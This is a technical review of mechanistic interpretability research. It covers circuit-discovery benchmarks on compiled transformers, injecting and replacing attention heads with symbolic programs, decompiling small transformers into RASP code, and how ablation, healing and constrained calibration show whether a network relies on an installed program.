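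"Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability" tested ACDC on two Tracr networks, one that computes the fraction of tokens so far that are "x" and one that reverses a list. ACDC did poorly on both when it replaced a connection's signal with the signal from another input. When it replaced signals with zeros, it recovered both circuits perfectly at any threshold above zero. One likely reason for the difference is that some connections in a compiled network carry constants. A constant is the same on every input, so replacing it with its value on another input changes nothing, and ACDC discards a connection that the program needs.

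Zero ablation suits Tracr networks because most of their weights and activations are already zero. Each variable also has its own dimensions, and the compiler doesn't build a second route to the answer. Ordinary training doesn't guarantee any of these properties. A trained network can represent more features than it has dimensions by overlapping them, which is called superposition, so one ablation may disturb several features. Lindner and colleagues deliberately produced superposition by compressing a compiled network's residual stream. In the compressed networks, unnecessary features disappeared and less important ones overlapped.

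Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues (2024) built *InterpBench*, a harder test made of 86 networks with known circuits and more realistic weights. To make each network, they assigned each step of a program to a component of a new transformer, then trained the transformer with interchange interventions. In each intervention, they replaced a component's activation with its activation on another input, made the matching replacement in the program, and penalised the network if the two outputs differed. With this penalty alone, some unassigned components still affected the answer, so the researchers added a second penalty for any change in the answer when they replaced an unassigned component's activation.

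On the 16 main networks, ACDC was better at ranking true connections above false ones than subnetwork probing, a method that learns which components to keep (p ≈ 0.0004). The effect size was 0.742, so a randomly chosen ACDC score would beat a randomly chosen subnetwork probing score about 74% of the time. Edge attribution patching, a faster method that estimates importance from gradients, did much worse than ACDC, with an effect size of 0.91 in ACDC's favour. A version of edge attribution patching that averages gradients over several points did not differ significantly from ACDC (p ≈ 0.10). Circuits were generally easier for ACDC to recover in the original Tracr networks than in the retrained ones.

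Zero ablation worked on Tracr but gave the opposite result in a network that subtracts the fraction of closing tokens from the fraction of opening ones. Resampling this network's unassigned components had no measurable effect, but zeroing the median one changed the output 75% of the time. A researcher who had chosen zero ablation because of the Tracr results would have put most of these components in the circuit.

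The true circuits also sometimes did badly when tested alone. When Gupta and colleagues mean-ablated everything outside the circuit, accuracy on the 14 classification tasks ranged from 63% to 100%. Removing many components at once can push the remaining ones into states that never occurred in training, so even a correct circuit can look insufficient. But Gupta and colleagues concede that their circuits may not be entirely true. Their training replaced unassigned components one at a time, so these components could still back each other up. For later networks in the collection, they replaced random groups of these components together to discourage this.

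Gupta and colleagues' network still differs greatly from an ordinary one. On indirect-object identification, resampling any component assigned to its circuit changed at least 48% of answers, while resampling any other component changed at most 0.1%. In GPT-2 Small, the averages were 2.8% inside the published circuit and 0.9% outside it, excluding the first MLP layer. Some components outside GPT-2 Small's circuit had larger effects than some inside it.

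### Putting a program into GPT-2

Vergara-Browne and Soto (2025), in *Tracr-Injection*, tried to get a known program into a network that already had its own ways of computing. They compiled three algorithms with Tracr: adding two numbers, counting the letter x in a string, and checking whether each type of bracket balances. They then fine-tuned GPT-2 Large so that a linear map $P$ could recover the compiled network's variables from its residual stream. With $h_i$ and $c_i$ as the two networks' residual streams after layer $i$, training reduced the average of

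$$1-\cos(P h_i, c_i)$$

over the compiled network's layers, alongside the errors on the task. A third term kept predictions on ordinary text close to the original model's.

They also forced the model to depend on the injected variables. After the last matched layer, they kept the part of the residual stream that $P$ reads and replaced the rest with that of another training example. On held-out examples, the model correctly answered 95.0% of additions, 99.2% of counts and 99.9% of bracket checks. Ordinary fine-tuning did slightly better on all three (99.7%, 99.8% and 100%).

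Vergara-Browne and Soto tested whether GPT-2 used the variables by adding noise to the directions that encoded the answer. This lowered accuracy considerably more than adding equally strong noise to the same number of random directions, so later layers depend on the answer directions, as the training required. The test doesn't show that GPT-2 reached the answer through the program's steps, because an ordinary neural computation could write the same answer to those directions.

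Inputs unlike the training data are more informative, because the program predicts where the model should succeed.

| Test | Compiled program can solve it | Injected model (%) | Fine-tuned model (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Addition with repeated carrying, such as 299 + 1 | yes | 47.8 | 49.1 |
| Counting in strings made only of x | yes | 21.9 | 33.3 |
| Counting x with every y changed to z | yes | 4.6 | 3.0 |
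| Bracket strings missing their last bracket | yes | 96.6 | 75.3 |
| Bracket strings three times as long | no | 98.5 | 88.6 |
| A new type of bracket | no | 99.1 | 84.3 |

The program counts x and ignores every other letter, so changing y to z should make no difference. But the injected model's accuracy fell from 99.2% to 4.6%. Injection clearly helped with brackets, but the model also handled a bracket type that the compiled program has no rule for. Vergara-Browne and Soto conclude that the model doesn't represent the same variables on inputs far from its training data. They ran each experiment with a single random seed, so some smaller differences could be noise. The drop on z, however, would be hard to explain if the network ran the injected program.

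## How well can programs replace parts of a trained network?

Vergara-Browne and Soto trained GPT-2 to use programs they had chosen in advance. Hayes and colleagues instead left the network's weights unchanged, had a language model write a program for each attention head, and measured how much performance fell when the programs supplied the attention patterns.

### Writing a program for every head

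The researchers first ran each model on TinyStories, a dataset of short, simple stories, and recorded every head's attention patterns. For each head, they kept the largest 2.5% of the attention weights and listed each one with its pair of tokens. They then gave these lists to a language model (Claude Sonnet 4 or GPT-4o) in a prompt of about 4,000 tokens and asked it for a Python function that takes a sentence and returns an attention matrix.

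The function can't access the head's queries or keys, but it can call standard Python libraries, including spaCy, which labels the grammatical structure of a sentence. spaCy's parser is a trained neural network, so a program that calls it doesn't consist entirely of readable rules.

Programs that failed to run scored zero. For each working program, the researchers picked the sentences it matched best and worst, gave these to the language model as feedback, and asked for one revision. They kept whichever version did better on held-out sentences. Finally, they scored every program written for a model against every head in that model and assigned each head the program that scored highest on it.

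The result was 1,664 programs, one for each head in four models: BERT-base and GPT-2 Small (144 heads each), TinyLlama-1.1B (704) and Llama-3B (672). The API calls cost about $150.

### Intersection over union

The score that ranks the programs is intersection over union (IoU). It compares a head's real attention pattern $A$ with the program's pattern $\hat A$, entry by entry:

$$\mathrm{IoU}(A,\hat A)=\frac{\sum_{i,j}\min(A_{ij},\hat A_{ij})}{\sum_{i,j}\max(A_{ij},\hat A_{ij})}$$

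Take a sentence of three tokens and a program that always attends to the first one:

$$A=\begin{bmatrix}1&0&0\\0.8&0.2&0\\0.6&0.1&0.3\end{bmatrix}\qquad \hat A=\begin{bmatrix}1&0&0\\1&0&0\\1&0&0\end{bmatrix}$$

The smaller entries in each pair add up to 1 + 0.8 + 0.6 = 2.4, and the larger ones to 1 + 1.2 + 1.4 = 3.6, so the IoU is 0.67. The program puts 2.4 of the 3 units of attention, or 80%, in the right place. Because every row adds up to one, an overlap of $o$ gives an IoU of $o/(2-o)$, which is lower than the overlap unless the match is perfect. On the other hand, a program gets the first row right automatically in a model like GPT-2, where the first token can attend only to itself.

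IoU also gives every row the same weight, so a high score can hide an error in the row that matters. Suppose that in a 20-token prompt, a head attends from the last position to an opening quotation mark in the middle, and from the other 19 positions to the first token. A program that always attends to the first token gets the last row completely wrong, which is the only row that matters for closing the quote, but it still has an IoU of 19/21, or 0.90, because it gets the other 19 rows right.

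Hayes and colleagues report different average scores in different places. The abstract gives a median "as high as 70%" for the three models other than BERT. The main text and an appendix give these means:

| | GPT-2 | TinyLlama-1.1B | Llama-3B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best program, main text | 0.69 | 0.74 | 0.79 |
| Best program, appendix | 0.61 | 0.67 | not given |
| Program written for that head, appendix | 0.46 | 0.28 | not given |

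The two sets of means seem to describe the same quantity, and the paper doesn't explain why they differ. The appendix also describes Llama-3B's scores as generally moderate compared with GPT-2's high-confidence matches, while the main text states that fit improves with model size. The safest reading is that the programs put roughly three quarters or more of the attention in the right place on average, with wide variation. The paper reports that a substantial fraction of heads score below 0.60. The fit is worst for BERT, whose heads can attend to later tokens as well as earlier ones.

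For 95.8% of GPT-2's heads (all but six of 144), the best program was one that the language model had written for a different head. In TinyLlama the figure was 99.9% (all but one of 704). Hayes and colleagues take this to mean that some programs are general enough to approximate many heads, and a large share of GPT-2's heads do match programs that mostly attend to the first token. But it also means that the winning program is usually a generic pattern that happens to fit. In the Llama figures, they note that heads in the same group can attend mainly to the first token and occasionally do something else. A generic program can leave out the occasional behaviour with very little reduction in IoU.

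### What replacement costs

To test the programs inside a model, Hayes and colleagues replaced heads cumulatively in order of IoU, starting with the best fits. They measured perplexity, which expresses a model's uncertainty about the next token as a number of equally likely choices. With 25% of heads replaced, the average rise in perplexity on TinyStories was "as low as" 16%, which could mean the average over three models or the best result among them. The researchers had also used TinyStories to write the programs, so this is a favourable test.

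They also ran the modified models on six multiple-choice benchmarks covering science, physical and social common sense, and cause and effect. Accuracy stayed about the same with 30% to 40% of heads replaced. But each benchmark had only 200 questions, so a score near 50% has a 95% margin of error of about seven percentage points. A modest loss could therefore go unnoticed.

Even at these levels, most of the network is still neural, because the programs replace only attention patterns. Replacing the patterns in 36 of GPT-2 Small's heads (25%) makes about 3.5 million query and key weights unnecessary, which is less than 3% of the model's roughly 124 million parameters.

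### Replacement against deletion

Low cost could mean that the programs are good or that the heads don't matter. Two controls bear on this.

In the first control, each replaced head got a random program from any of the language model's six program categories except the one containing the head's best fit. Perplexity rose by more than 1,000% within the first 5% to 10% of heads replaced. With 25% of its heads replaced, Llama-3B scored 25.7% on ARC-Easy and 48.3% on PIQA, close to guessing on four-choice and two-choice questions. So arbitrary attention patterns do not preserve the network's performance. The categories overlap more than intended (the check for separation failed on all three models), but that should have made the damage milder, and it was still severe.

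The second control deleted the same heads in the same order by setting their outputs to zero. Deletion did far less harm than the wrong programs, probably because a head given the wrong program copies information that later layers don't normally receive from it, whereas a deleted head copies nothing. The wrong-category programs are therefore easy to beat, and deletion is the better comparison.

On the question-answering benchmarks, deleting heads worked about as well as replacing them with programs until roughly half of GPT-2's heads and a third of TinyLlama's were removed. On perplexity, the programs beat deletion at every level tested in GPT-2 and Llama-3B, but in TinyLlama the two were indistinguishable up to about a quarter of heads.

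If a model works equally well without a head, a program that replaces the head harmlessly hasn't had to reproduce anything useful. One way to put this in numbers is to ask how much of the damage from deletion the program prevents:

$$R=\frac{L_{\text{deleted}}-L_{\text{program}}}{L_{\text{deleted}}-L_{\text{original}}}$$

Here $L$ is the model's average loss. If deleting a group of heads raises the loss by 0.50 and replacing them with programs raises it by 0.10, the programs recover 80% of the heads' contribution. If deleting the heads raises the loss by only 0.001, there is almost nothing to recover, so even a perfect $R$ would be little evidence of what the heads compute.

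Hayes and colleagues accept much of this. They think the first heads in the IoU order are mostly attention sinks, which attend to a token such as the first one and contribute little to the output. They say that replacing these heads with programs is interchangeable with deleting them, and that the programs' advantage over deletion comes from the heads replaced later. They also suggest that the small gains some models showed at low replacement levels may be a pruning effect.

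This answer is reasonable, and the perplexity results support it. But it doesn't support the paper's stronger claim that the method can "almost completely capture the functional role" of up to 30% to 40% of heads. In GPT-2, the benchmark results distinguish replacing heads with programs from deleting them only above that range.

Even the later advantage may not mean that the programs track the input. A program with a roughly typical attention pattern could beat deletion just by keeping much of the head's average output, which deletion removes. Mean ablation would be a stricter control. A narrow task such as quote closing, where Somani installed program heads, allows an even stricter test because the correct source token is known for every prompt.

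### Turning a whole trained network into code

Fitting programs to heads one at a time leaves the MLP layers and the copying unexplained. Huang, Bakalova and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering Interpretable Algorithms by Decompiling Transformers to RASP*, tried to translate whole transformers. They trained small GPT-2-style models in the standard way, without the constraints Friedman and colleagues used, then converted them to a dialect of RASP whose attention uses softmax.

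The translation follows paths through the network, starting with two variables, the token and the position at each place in the text. Whenever an attention head reads a variable, the translation adds a new variable to the program for what the head copied. The residual stream is a sum, so the program can treat each path separately and add the results at the end. The translation is exact if each normalisation step can be replaced by a fixed linear map.

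An exact translation of a network into a program can be far too long to read. For the task of finding the most frequent token, a network with one layer of four heads became 56 lines, and one with four such layers became 16,201,616 lines. Huang and colleagues therefore learned which parts they could replace with constants, and substituted standard operations for the remaining matrices and MLP functions where possible. Both networks then became the same kind of three-line program, which averages the tokens so far, uses the averages as logits, and picks the largest.

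A slightly longer program checks brackets nested at most four deep:

```
freq    = average of all tokens so far, including the start marker
allowed = f(freq)
```

After the start marker and the string `(()`, the frequencies are 1/4 for the marker, 1/2 for opening brackets and 1/4 for closing brackets. The function `f` allows another opening bracket if the opening frequency minus the closing frequency is less than four times the marker's frequency. It allows the string to end only if the bracket frequencies are equal. Here the difference is 1/4, so another bracket may open but the string can't end. This rule is the researchers' description of `f`, a numerical function they illustrate on 11 sample inputs, so the readable program still contains a numerical part.

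A decompilation counted as successful if the program gave the same answer as the network at every scored position on at least 90% of inputs. The networks were trained on inputs of up to 50 tokens and tested on inputs of up to 150. Eight of 11 algorithmic tasks produced a network that still worked on the longer inputs, and all eight networks could be decompiled. The networks for the other three tasks (parity, binary addition and copying strings with repeated symbols) didn't work on the longer inputs and couldn't be decompiled. Among 17 formal languages, which are sets of strings defined by exact rules, 14 produced a network that worked on the longer inputs, but only nine of those networks could be decompiled. In the other five, no linear map could replace the normalisation steps.

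The link between working on longer inputs and being decompilable is also looser than those counts suggest. When the researchers trained ten networks per task from different random seeds, they got these results:

| Task | Worked on longer inputs | Decompiled | Different programs found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most frequent token | 10 | 10 | 1 |
| Most frequent bit | 10 | 10 | 1 |
| Most frequent bit, three interleaved strings | 0 | 2 | 2 |
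| Count from one number to another | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Sort | 10 | 10 | 2 |
| Copy, no repeated tokens | 7 | 7 | 3 |
| Copy in reverse, no repeated tokens | 8 | 9 | 4 |
| Copy, no repeated pairs of tokens | 10 | 7 | 4 |

At least three networks yielded a program but did not work on longer inputs, and at least three others worked on longer inputs but did not yield a program. Nine networks that copy their input in reverse order yielded four different programs, so knowing the task is not enough to know which program a network runs.

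A more serious problem for declared domains is that decompiling can fail even where a network is right on nearly every input. Huang and colleagues tested six networks that were at least 99.4% accurate up to 50 tokens but failed on long inputs. Decompiling them on the shorter inputs alone worked for three. For the other three, making the normalisation linear left almost no matching answers, and the method found no short program.

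Passing the match test shows only that the program is sufficient. The exact translation contains every path in the network, but the short program may lack backup paths that pruning removed, as in the OR network.

Huang and colleagues did not try the method on language models. They doubt that simple RASP code could express a whole language model, because the training data are too varied. They do consider it plausible that such models contain small programs for particular tasks. One candidate is the induction head, which finds an earlier occurrence of the current token and copies the token that followed it. Their network for copying strings without repeated tokens used the same mechanism.

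### Building the network to suit the program

Some of these obstacles disappear if researchers design the network for extraction. In *Weights to Code*, Zhang, Bi and colleagues (2026) extended Friedman and colleagues' approach from categories to numbers. In their Discrete Transformer, each head ends up copying one number from one position, and each small MLP normally combines two numbers. After training, the researchers check whether a head reads from a fixed distance back or picks the largest or smallest recent value. A search over formulas then finds an expression for each MLP.

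One task was to tell whether exactly one of the last two bits is 1. The extracted code simplified to $x_t + x_{t-1} - 2x_t x_{t-1}$, which is correct. The programs had an accuracy of 1.00 on 20 of 24 integer tasks. The failures included dividing by three (0.67) and simulating magnetic motion (0.02). Zhang and colleagues had already left out tasks whose rules the formula search couldn't express, so the success rate applies only to a favourable selection of tasks.

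Networks can produce the same behaviour through different mechanisms. A network trained to return the larger of the last two numbers normally computed it in an MLP, as $x_{t-1} + \max(0, x_t - x_{t-1})$. When the network was trained without MLPs, an attention head found the larger number and copied it. A program that describes how one of these networks works would misdescribe the other, even though both give the same answers.

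### Learning a program without the network

A program can match a task perfectly even if no network was used to produce it. In *Synthesis and Verification of Transformer Programs*, Jiang, Hague and colleagues (2026) learned C-RASP programs directly from labelled strings. C-RASP is a version of RASP whose programs count how many positions so far meet a condition and compare the counts. The search changes one rule at a time and keeps any change that improves the score, which is based mainly on the number of misclassified strings. To avoid getting stuck, it sometimes accepts a worse program, but less often as the search goes on.

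With 1,000 examples per language, the search found programs with perfect training and test accuracy for 13 of 18 languages, each in under 91 seconds. Its best training accuracies on four languages that C-RASP can't express ranged from 75.75% to 83.12%. Three of those four are the formal languages on which Huang and colleagues' transformers failed at longer lengths.

Jiang and colleagues can also prove a program correct, rather than only measure its test accuracy, when they have a correct reference program. They search for a smaller program and pass it to a model checker, a tool that tries to prove that the two programs agree on strings of every length. If the proof fails, the checker returns a string on which they differ, and the search continues with that string as a new example. This produced a verified program for 15 of the 18 languages within the 300-second time limit.

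One of the 15 was the language of two-symbol strings in which a particular symbol, say 0, never occurs three times in a row. It has a very short C-RASP program:

```
triple = this token and the two before it are all 0
accept = triple has been true 0 times so far
```

Huang and colleagues trained a two-layer transformer on the same language. It scored 100% at every length they tested, up to 150 tokens, but they could not decompile it. The two-line program predicts the transformer's answers, but nobody has shown that the transformer implements it.

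## Does a network rely on a program installed in it?

A researcher who installs a program in a network knows that the program runs, but the network may still get its answers some other way. Somani met this problem repeatedly when putting program heads into two transformers, one with about 8,000 parameters and one the size of GPT-2. After further training, both networks gave correct answers again, and both could do so without the program.

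Somani first posted the paper in May 2026 and added the program heads in a revision dated July 28. The work is a single-author preprint, and no replication seems to have appeared by early December 2026. Somani has released the code, the protocols and a record for each prompt, so other researchers could check much of the result without training a model.

### Healing the small network

Somani trained the small network on two tasks at once, closing quotations and closing square or curly brackets. The network has a vocabulary of 32 tokens, and each task has a declared domain of 128 prompts, few enough to run them all.

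To replace a head, Somani looks for a program that leaves the network's choice between the two candidate tokens unchanged on every prompt. The program's attention pattern doesn't have to resemble the head's. Hayes and colleagues ranked programs by that resemblance, but Somani uses it only as a diagnostic.

Installing a program can disturb the layers after it, so the network may need further training with the program in place, called healing. Somani tried three training objectives in turn.

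Plain healing penalises only wrong answers. It restored the network's behaviour, but the network routed around the program, and removing the program then made no difference. A toy calculation shows why this can easily happen. Suppose the margin for the correct mark is the sum of what the program head contributes, $p$, and what nine neural components contribute, minus a fixed lean towards the wrong mark:

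$$m = p + n_1 + \dots + n_9 - b$$

The usual training loss for a choice between two tokens is $\log(1+e^{-m})$. Its slope is the same for all ten contributions:

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial p} = \frac{\partial L}{\partial n_k} = -\frac{1}{1+e^{m}}$$

If all ten start at zero, $b$ is 1 and they learn at the same rate, then raising the margin from −1 to 1 adds 0.2 to each of them. The program supplies 0.2 of the increase and the neural components supply 1.8, so removing the program leaves a margin of 0.8 and the answer is still right. The loss has no term that favours the program, and the neural components contribute more simply because there are more of them. Training longer doesn't help much, since the slope is only about 0.007 by the time the margin reaches 5.

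Somani next added a penalty based on ablating heads one at a time, which moved the mechanism to a different head. Single ablations don't rule this out. The AND network described earlier would satisfy a penalty that checks only whether removing the program head makes the answer wrong, yet with further training its neural head could take over most of the computation.

The third objective removes the program heads individually and together, and it constrains both the full network and the circuit running alone. This was not enough at first, because a new neural path had appeared when Somani extracted the circuit again. After Somani replaced one more head with a program, the mechanism stayed in place. In the final circuits, no active head computes its attention pattern from queries and keys.

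Including ablation in training makes it weaker evidence that the network relies on the program. Ablation is normally evidence because nobody trained the network to respond to it in a particular way. Once the training objective includes ablation, a network can satisfy it by learning to fail when the program is missing. For example, a neural route might still work out the correct mark while another component pushes towards the wrong one unless it receives the program head's signal. Testing the circuit alone helps because it removes interference from outside the circuit, but the test still measures something that training optimised for. It's also unclear how well the approach would scale. Somani had to trace the mechanism through only one extra head in a tiny network, and a model the size of GPT-2 Small has many more heads to which it could move.

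Gupta and colleagues had met a related problem while building *InterpBench*, where their first penalty left unassigned components unchecked. In their example, the program computes $3x+2$ and the network has three components, only one of them assigned to a step of the program. The assigned component could output $3x+2$ while the other two output $x$ and $-x$. The extra outputs cancel, so replacing the assigned component's value with its value on another input always gives the answer the program predicts. But if the input is 1 and a researcher replaces only the $x$ component's value with its value for an input of 4, the output changes from 5 to 8.

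Somani's third objective makes the network depend on the program, while Gupta and colleagues' second penalty, which covers the unassigned components, makes it stop depending on everything else. Neither goal implies the other. For example, an AND network depends on both the program and a neural head, so it meets the first goal but not the second. Under the penalty, an unassigned component can also still add a constant to the output, because the constant stays the same when Gupta and colleagues swap in the component's value from another input.

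### Healing at GPT-2 scale

The larger network is a GPT-2-style model that Somani built to be easier to analyse formally. It uses sparsemax, an alternative to softmax that can give a token an attention weight of exactly zero, and simpler neurons than GPT-2's. Somani also removed the normalisation steps by training the model further on about 1.3 billion tokens. The declared domain is a fixed list of 1,280 quote-closing prompts.

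Somani installed the programs in heads 7.11 and 9.0. (Lan and colleagues also studied a head labelled 7.11, but it is an unrelated head in OpenAI's GPT-2 Small.) After healing, the network chose the right mark on every prompt. Somani then removed both program heads together, and none of the full model's decisions changed.

A neural route therefore covered the whole domain. Healing might have created a new bypass, a neural route that training builds after the program is in place, as had happened in the small network. Or the model might have had a native route, one that existed before anyone installed a program. A better training objective could prevent a new bypass, but it would not by itself remove a native route.

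To find out, Somani removed heads 7.11 and 9.0 from the untouched model. It still made the correct decision on 1,256 of the 1,280 prompts (98.1%). The native route already existed before healing, which only had to cover the other 24 prompts.

| Network | Correct with both heads removed |
|---|---|
| Untouched | 1,256 of 1,280 |
| After healing | 1,280 of 1,280 |

With the audit, the result requires a new bypass on only 24 of the 1,280 prompts. Without it, the natural conclusion would have been that healing had taught the network to avoid the program on all of them. The network's answers on the other 1,256 would probably have survived removal however carefully Somani had designed the healing. The numbers don't establish that the healed network handles those 1,256 prompts in the same way as the untouched one, because healing could have strengthened the native route or replaced it with another.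 Nor do they show that the untouched model was using the native route before anyone removed the two heads, since that route could have been a dormant backup.

Other work on GPT-2 models makes a native route of this size less surprising. *When Bigger Becomes Brittle* (2026) measures how the rest of GPT-2 XL compensates when a researcher removes its retrieval heads. With ten removed, the total repair was 0.97 logits. Other attention heads and MLP layers, including the remaining retrieval heads, supplied 0.51 of this by changing their output. Much of the remainder came from copy-suppression heads, which normally lower the answer's logit and lowered it less after the removal. With twenty or more heads removed, the other components supplied at least twice as much repair as the copy-suppression heads. Normalisation never supplied more than 0.21 logits, and it can't supply any in Somani's network,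 which no longer has normalisation steps.

A researcher can check for a native route with one extra run over the prompts, before writing any program. If the original network barely relies on a head, matching answers before and after the program is installed are weak evidence for the program. Hayes and colleagues' deletion control raised the same problem for whole groups of heads.

### Can a network use a component it doesn't need?

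Removing the program heads from the healed network changed no decisions, so the network doesn't need them. It might still use them, just as the program head in the OR network adds to the margin even though the answer would be right without it.

*Does the Workspace Do the Work?* (He and Wu, 2026) provides trained examples of both possibilities. It studies small language models whose modules communicate through a shared broadcast, a design based on the global workspace theory of consciousness. The modules don't involve symbolic programs, but the problem is similar because the researchers build in a component and then have to find out whether the trained network uses it.

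In He and Wu's main design, one module stores who holds each object and another stores where each person is. To answer "Where is the football?", the network has to combine the two. He and Wu test how it does this by replacing the first module's message with the message it produces for a different "donor" input, chosen so that three possible explanations predict different answers. Suppose that in the original input Jeff has the football in the room and Bill is in the hospital, while in the donor input Bill has the football in the kitchen. If the second module doesn't use the message, the answer is still "room". If the message already contains the donor's final answer and the second module only passes it on, the answer becomes "kitchen". If the message identifies Bill and the second module retrieves his location from its own memory, the answer becomes "hospital". Across four models, 1,990 of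 2,048 answers matched the third prediction.

They also trained two models in a variant of this design where a single module reads all the facts. These models kept every component of the broadcast system and answered every test question correctly. But setting the broadcast to zero or replacing it with a donor's broadcast changed none of the 2,048 outputs. The single module was chaining the facts together internally. This is the clearest case of a built-in component that the trained models did not use.

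The result was different in two other models, which used the broadcast even though they could do almost entirely without it. He and Wu added a second route between the modules and zeroed the broadcast on half of the training examples, so that the networks learned to manage without it. When the broadcast was zeroed after training, one model lost only 22 of 512 answers and the other lost 6, so an ablation test makes the broadcast look nearly unnecessary. But replacing the message with a donor's changed 76 answers in the first model and 134 in the second to those predicted by combining the donor's message with local memory. Random noise of the same size did this only 3 and 2 times.

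The healed GPT-2-scale network could be either kind. Zeroing the program heads can't settle which, but a donor test could. A researcher would replace the program heads' output on a double-quoted prompt with their output on a matching single-quoted one. Nothing should change if the network ignores the heads, but if it uses them, the margin for a double mark should shrink and some answers might flip. The test would be less informative than He and Wu's because quote closing has only two answers. It could show that the heads carry the type of mark to later layers, but not where in the network the type was computed.

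He and Wu also found that small changes in training can determine which part of a network computes the answer. They trained two models with the same architecture, in which the first module could read both sets of facts. One was trained on intact data and the other with the second module's location facts scrambled. Both answered at least 511 of 512 questions correctly, and both failed without the broadcast. In the model trained on intact data, the second module looked up the answer, while in the other, the first module worked out the answer and sent it. In four more models, scrambling the facts in only a quarter of the training examples was enough to produce mostly the second behaviour. This makes the migration in Somani's small network look less like a quirk of that network. When several divisions of labour give the same answers, the training setup determines which one the network learns,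 and accuracy alone doesn't show which it learned.

### Constrained calibration

At GPT-2 scale, Somani's solution was constrained calibration, which trains only weights inside the program heads and freezes the rest of the network. A short proof shows that this restriction makes a new bypass impossible.

Call the trainable weights inside the program heads $\theta$ and all the other weights $\phi$. The network's logits on a prompt $x$ are $F_{\phi,\theta}(x)$. Let $L_H$ be the operation that replaces the program heads' output with zeros. The weights in $\theta$ can affect the logits only through that output, so once it is zero they have no effect, and the result depends on $\phi$ alone:

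$$L_H F_{\phi,\theta}(x) = G_\phi(x)$$

Calibration changes $\theta$ to $\theta'$ and leaves $\phi$ as it was. Therefore

$$L_H F_{\phi,\theta'}(x) = G_\phi(x) = L_H F_{\phi,\theta}(x)$$

With the program heads removed, the network is the same before and after calibration. Nothing below layer 7 has changed, so the residual stream enters that layer with the same values. The program head there contributes zero in both versions, so the stream also leaves the layer with the same values. The same reasoning applies at layer 9, so the logits are the same too.

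The identity holds for every possible prompt, not just the 1,280 in the declared domain, and for all the logits as well as the final choice. It holds regardless of how long training runs or what loss it uses. This is a much stronger guarantee than the small network's training objectives could provide, because they only discouraged bypasses, and tests were needed to find any that remained.

The guarantee also requires freezing the bias vector that all twelve heads share in a GPT-2-style layer. The layer adds this set of constants to the heads' combined output, so any change calibration made to it would remain after the program head was removed. Somani published a cryptographic fingerprint of every frozen parameter, which lets others confirm that none of them changed. The guarantee applies only to zero ablation. Mean ablation replaces the head's output with its average, which depends on $\theta$,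 so calibration could change how well the network performs after mean ablation even with everything else frozen.

Within these limits, a researcher can choose how much of each program head to train. A single trainable scale factor per head would let training amplify the head's message without altering its content. If the output map $W_O$ were trainable, training could also change how the head writes its message into the residual stream. If the value map $W_V$ were trainable as well, training could change what the head extracts from the token it reads. In the network Somani settled on, both maps are trainable. For two heads, that is about 197,000 parameters, or roughly 0.16% of a model the size of GPT-2 Small.

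This was enough to produce the three-connection quote circuit described earlier, which keeps only one of the two program heads. Running alone, the circuit chooses the right mark on all 1,280 prompts. The program head is its only path from the opening mark to the answer, so the head must carry the type of mark. A head that always pushed towards one answer would have failed on every prompt with the other mark. But Somani used the same 1,280 prompts for calibration and for the final checks, and makes no claim about prompts outside the list. With 197,000 adjustable numbers, calibration may have fitted details of these templates.

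The difference from healing shows up on a single hard prompt. Suppose the rest of the network has a margin of −0.5, which is wrong, and the program head adds 0.3, so the full network is also wrong at −0.2. Healing can fix this by raising the rest of the network's margin to 1. The full margin becomes 1.3, but the answer is now right without the program. Calibration can't do that. It has to increase the program head's contribution, say from 0.3 to 1, which gives a full margin of 0.5. Removing the head brings the margin back to −0.5. (In a real network, later layers may respond to the head's output, so the contributions don't simply add up. The identity holds anyway.)

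On an easy prompt, where the rest of the network already has a margin of 2, calibration doesn't change the effect of removing the program, and the network still answers correctly. This is the main limitation of constrained calibration, because it preserves the native route as reliably as it prevents a new bypass. The audit found that the untouched network gets 1,256 prompts right without heads 7.11 and 9.0. By the identity, the calibrated network must get the same 1,256 right when its program heads are removed. The program can therefore make the difference between a right and a wrong answer in the full network on at most 24 prompts, or 1.9% of the domain.

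Removing the native route would mean changing the weights outside the program heads, which calibration forbids. But removing this route doesn't strictly conflict with ruling out a new bypass. There is no new bypass as long as the network without its program heads never gets a prompt right that it previously got wrong. Training could meet this condition and still weaken the native route, making the network worse without the program. However, the proof above would no longer apply, so a researcher would need another way to guarantee the condition.

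Somani raises a similar idea for behaviours spread across many components, where adjusting a few heads may not be enough. Somani proposes, as future work, fine-tuning the network so that the behaviour moves into a chosen symbolic module, while keeping an explicit identity for what remains when the module is removed. Constrained calibration would also be worth trying on an ordinary pretrained model with softmax attention. Somani thinks this may be possible because the method doesn't require a formal analysis of the frozen part of the network.

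## What does it mean when performance disappears with the program?

After constrained calibration, Somani had a circuit that answers all 1,280 prompts correctly through a single chain, from the embedding to MLP 0 (the lowest MLP layer) to program head 7.11 to the logits. Somani then cut each of the three connections in turn by setting its signal to zero. Each cut changed the answer on 640 prompts, leaving the circuit no better than guessing. Any circuit of this shape with a perfect score would lose the same 640 answers, whether or not its head ran a program, so the cuts don't show that the program is indispensable.

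### Cutting a chain

Somani calls a connection necessary if cutting it changes at least one answer in the declared domain. A short argument, which Somani doesn't give, predicts the exact number for this circuit. Let $x_j$ be the embedding at position $j$, $M$ the function that MLP 0 computes, and $\pi_j$ the weight the program gives position $j$ when the network chooses the closing mark. The margin for a double mark over a single one is

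$$m = u \cdot \sum_j \pi_j\, W_O W_V M(x_j) + c$$

where $u$ converts the head's output into a difference between two logits, and $c$ collects the fixed biases.

Cutting the head off from the logits leaves $m = c$. Cutting MLP 0 off from the head does the same, because the head then copies zeros. Cutting the embedding off from MLP 0 is less obvious, since the program works from the tokens themselves and still reads from the right place. But MLP 0 now receives zeros at every position, so it returns the same vector, $M(0)$, everywhere. If the attention weights sum to one, then

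$$\sum_j \pi_j\, W_O W_V M(0) = W_O W_V M(0)$$

and the head's output is the same wherever the program reads.

After any of these cuts, the margin is the same on every prompt, so the circuit always prints the same quotation mark. The domain has 640 double-quoted prompts and 640 single-quoted ones, so 640 answers change. If it had 900 double-quoted prompts and 380 single-quoted ones, each cut would change either 900 or 380 answers, even with the same circuit.

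The argument doesn't depend on what the program's rule is or on what the rest of the network can do. An ordinary attention head in the same position would also give 640. The number also doesn't distinguish one stage from another, since cutting off MLP 0, which supplies the type of mark, reduces performance exactly as much as cutting off the head that copies the type.

A necessity test is more informative for a circuit with several paths, because some of its parts may turn out to be unnecessary. Removing head 9.0 from the calibrated circuit, before the final extraction dropped it, changed no decisions, while removing head 7.11 left 640 decisions correct.

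### The same removals in the full model

The full model gives a very different picture, because the native route keeps most answers right without either program head.

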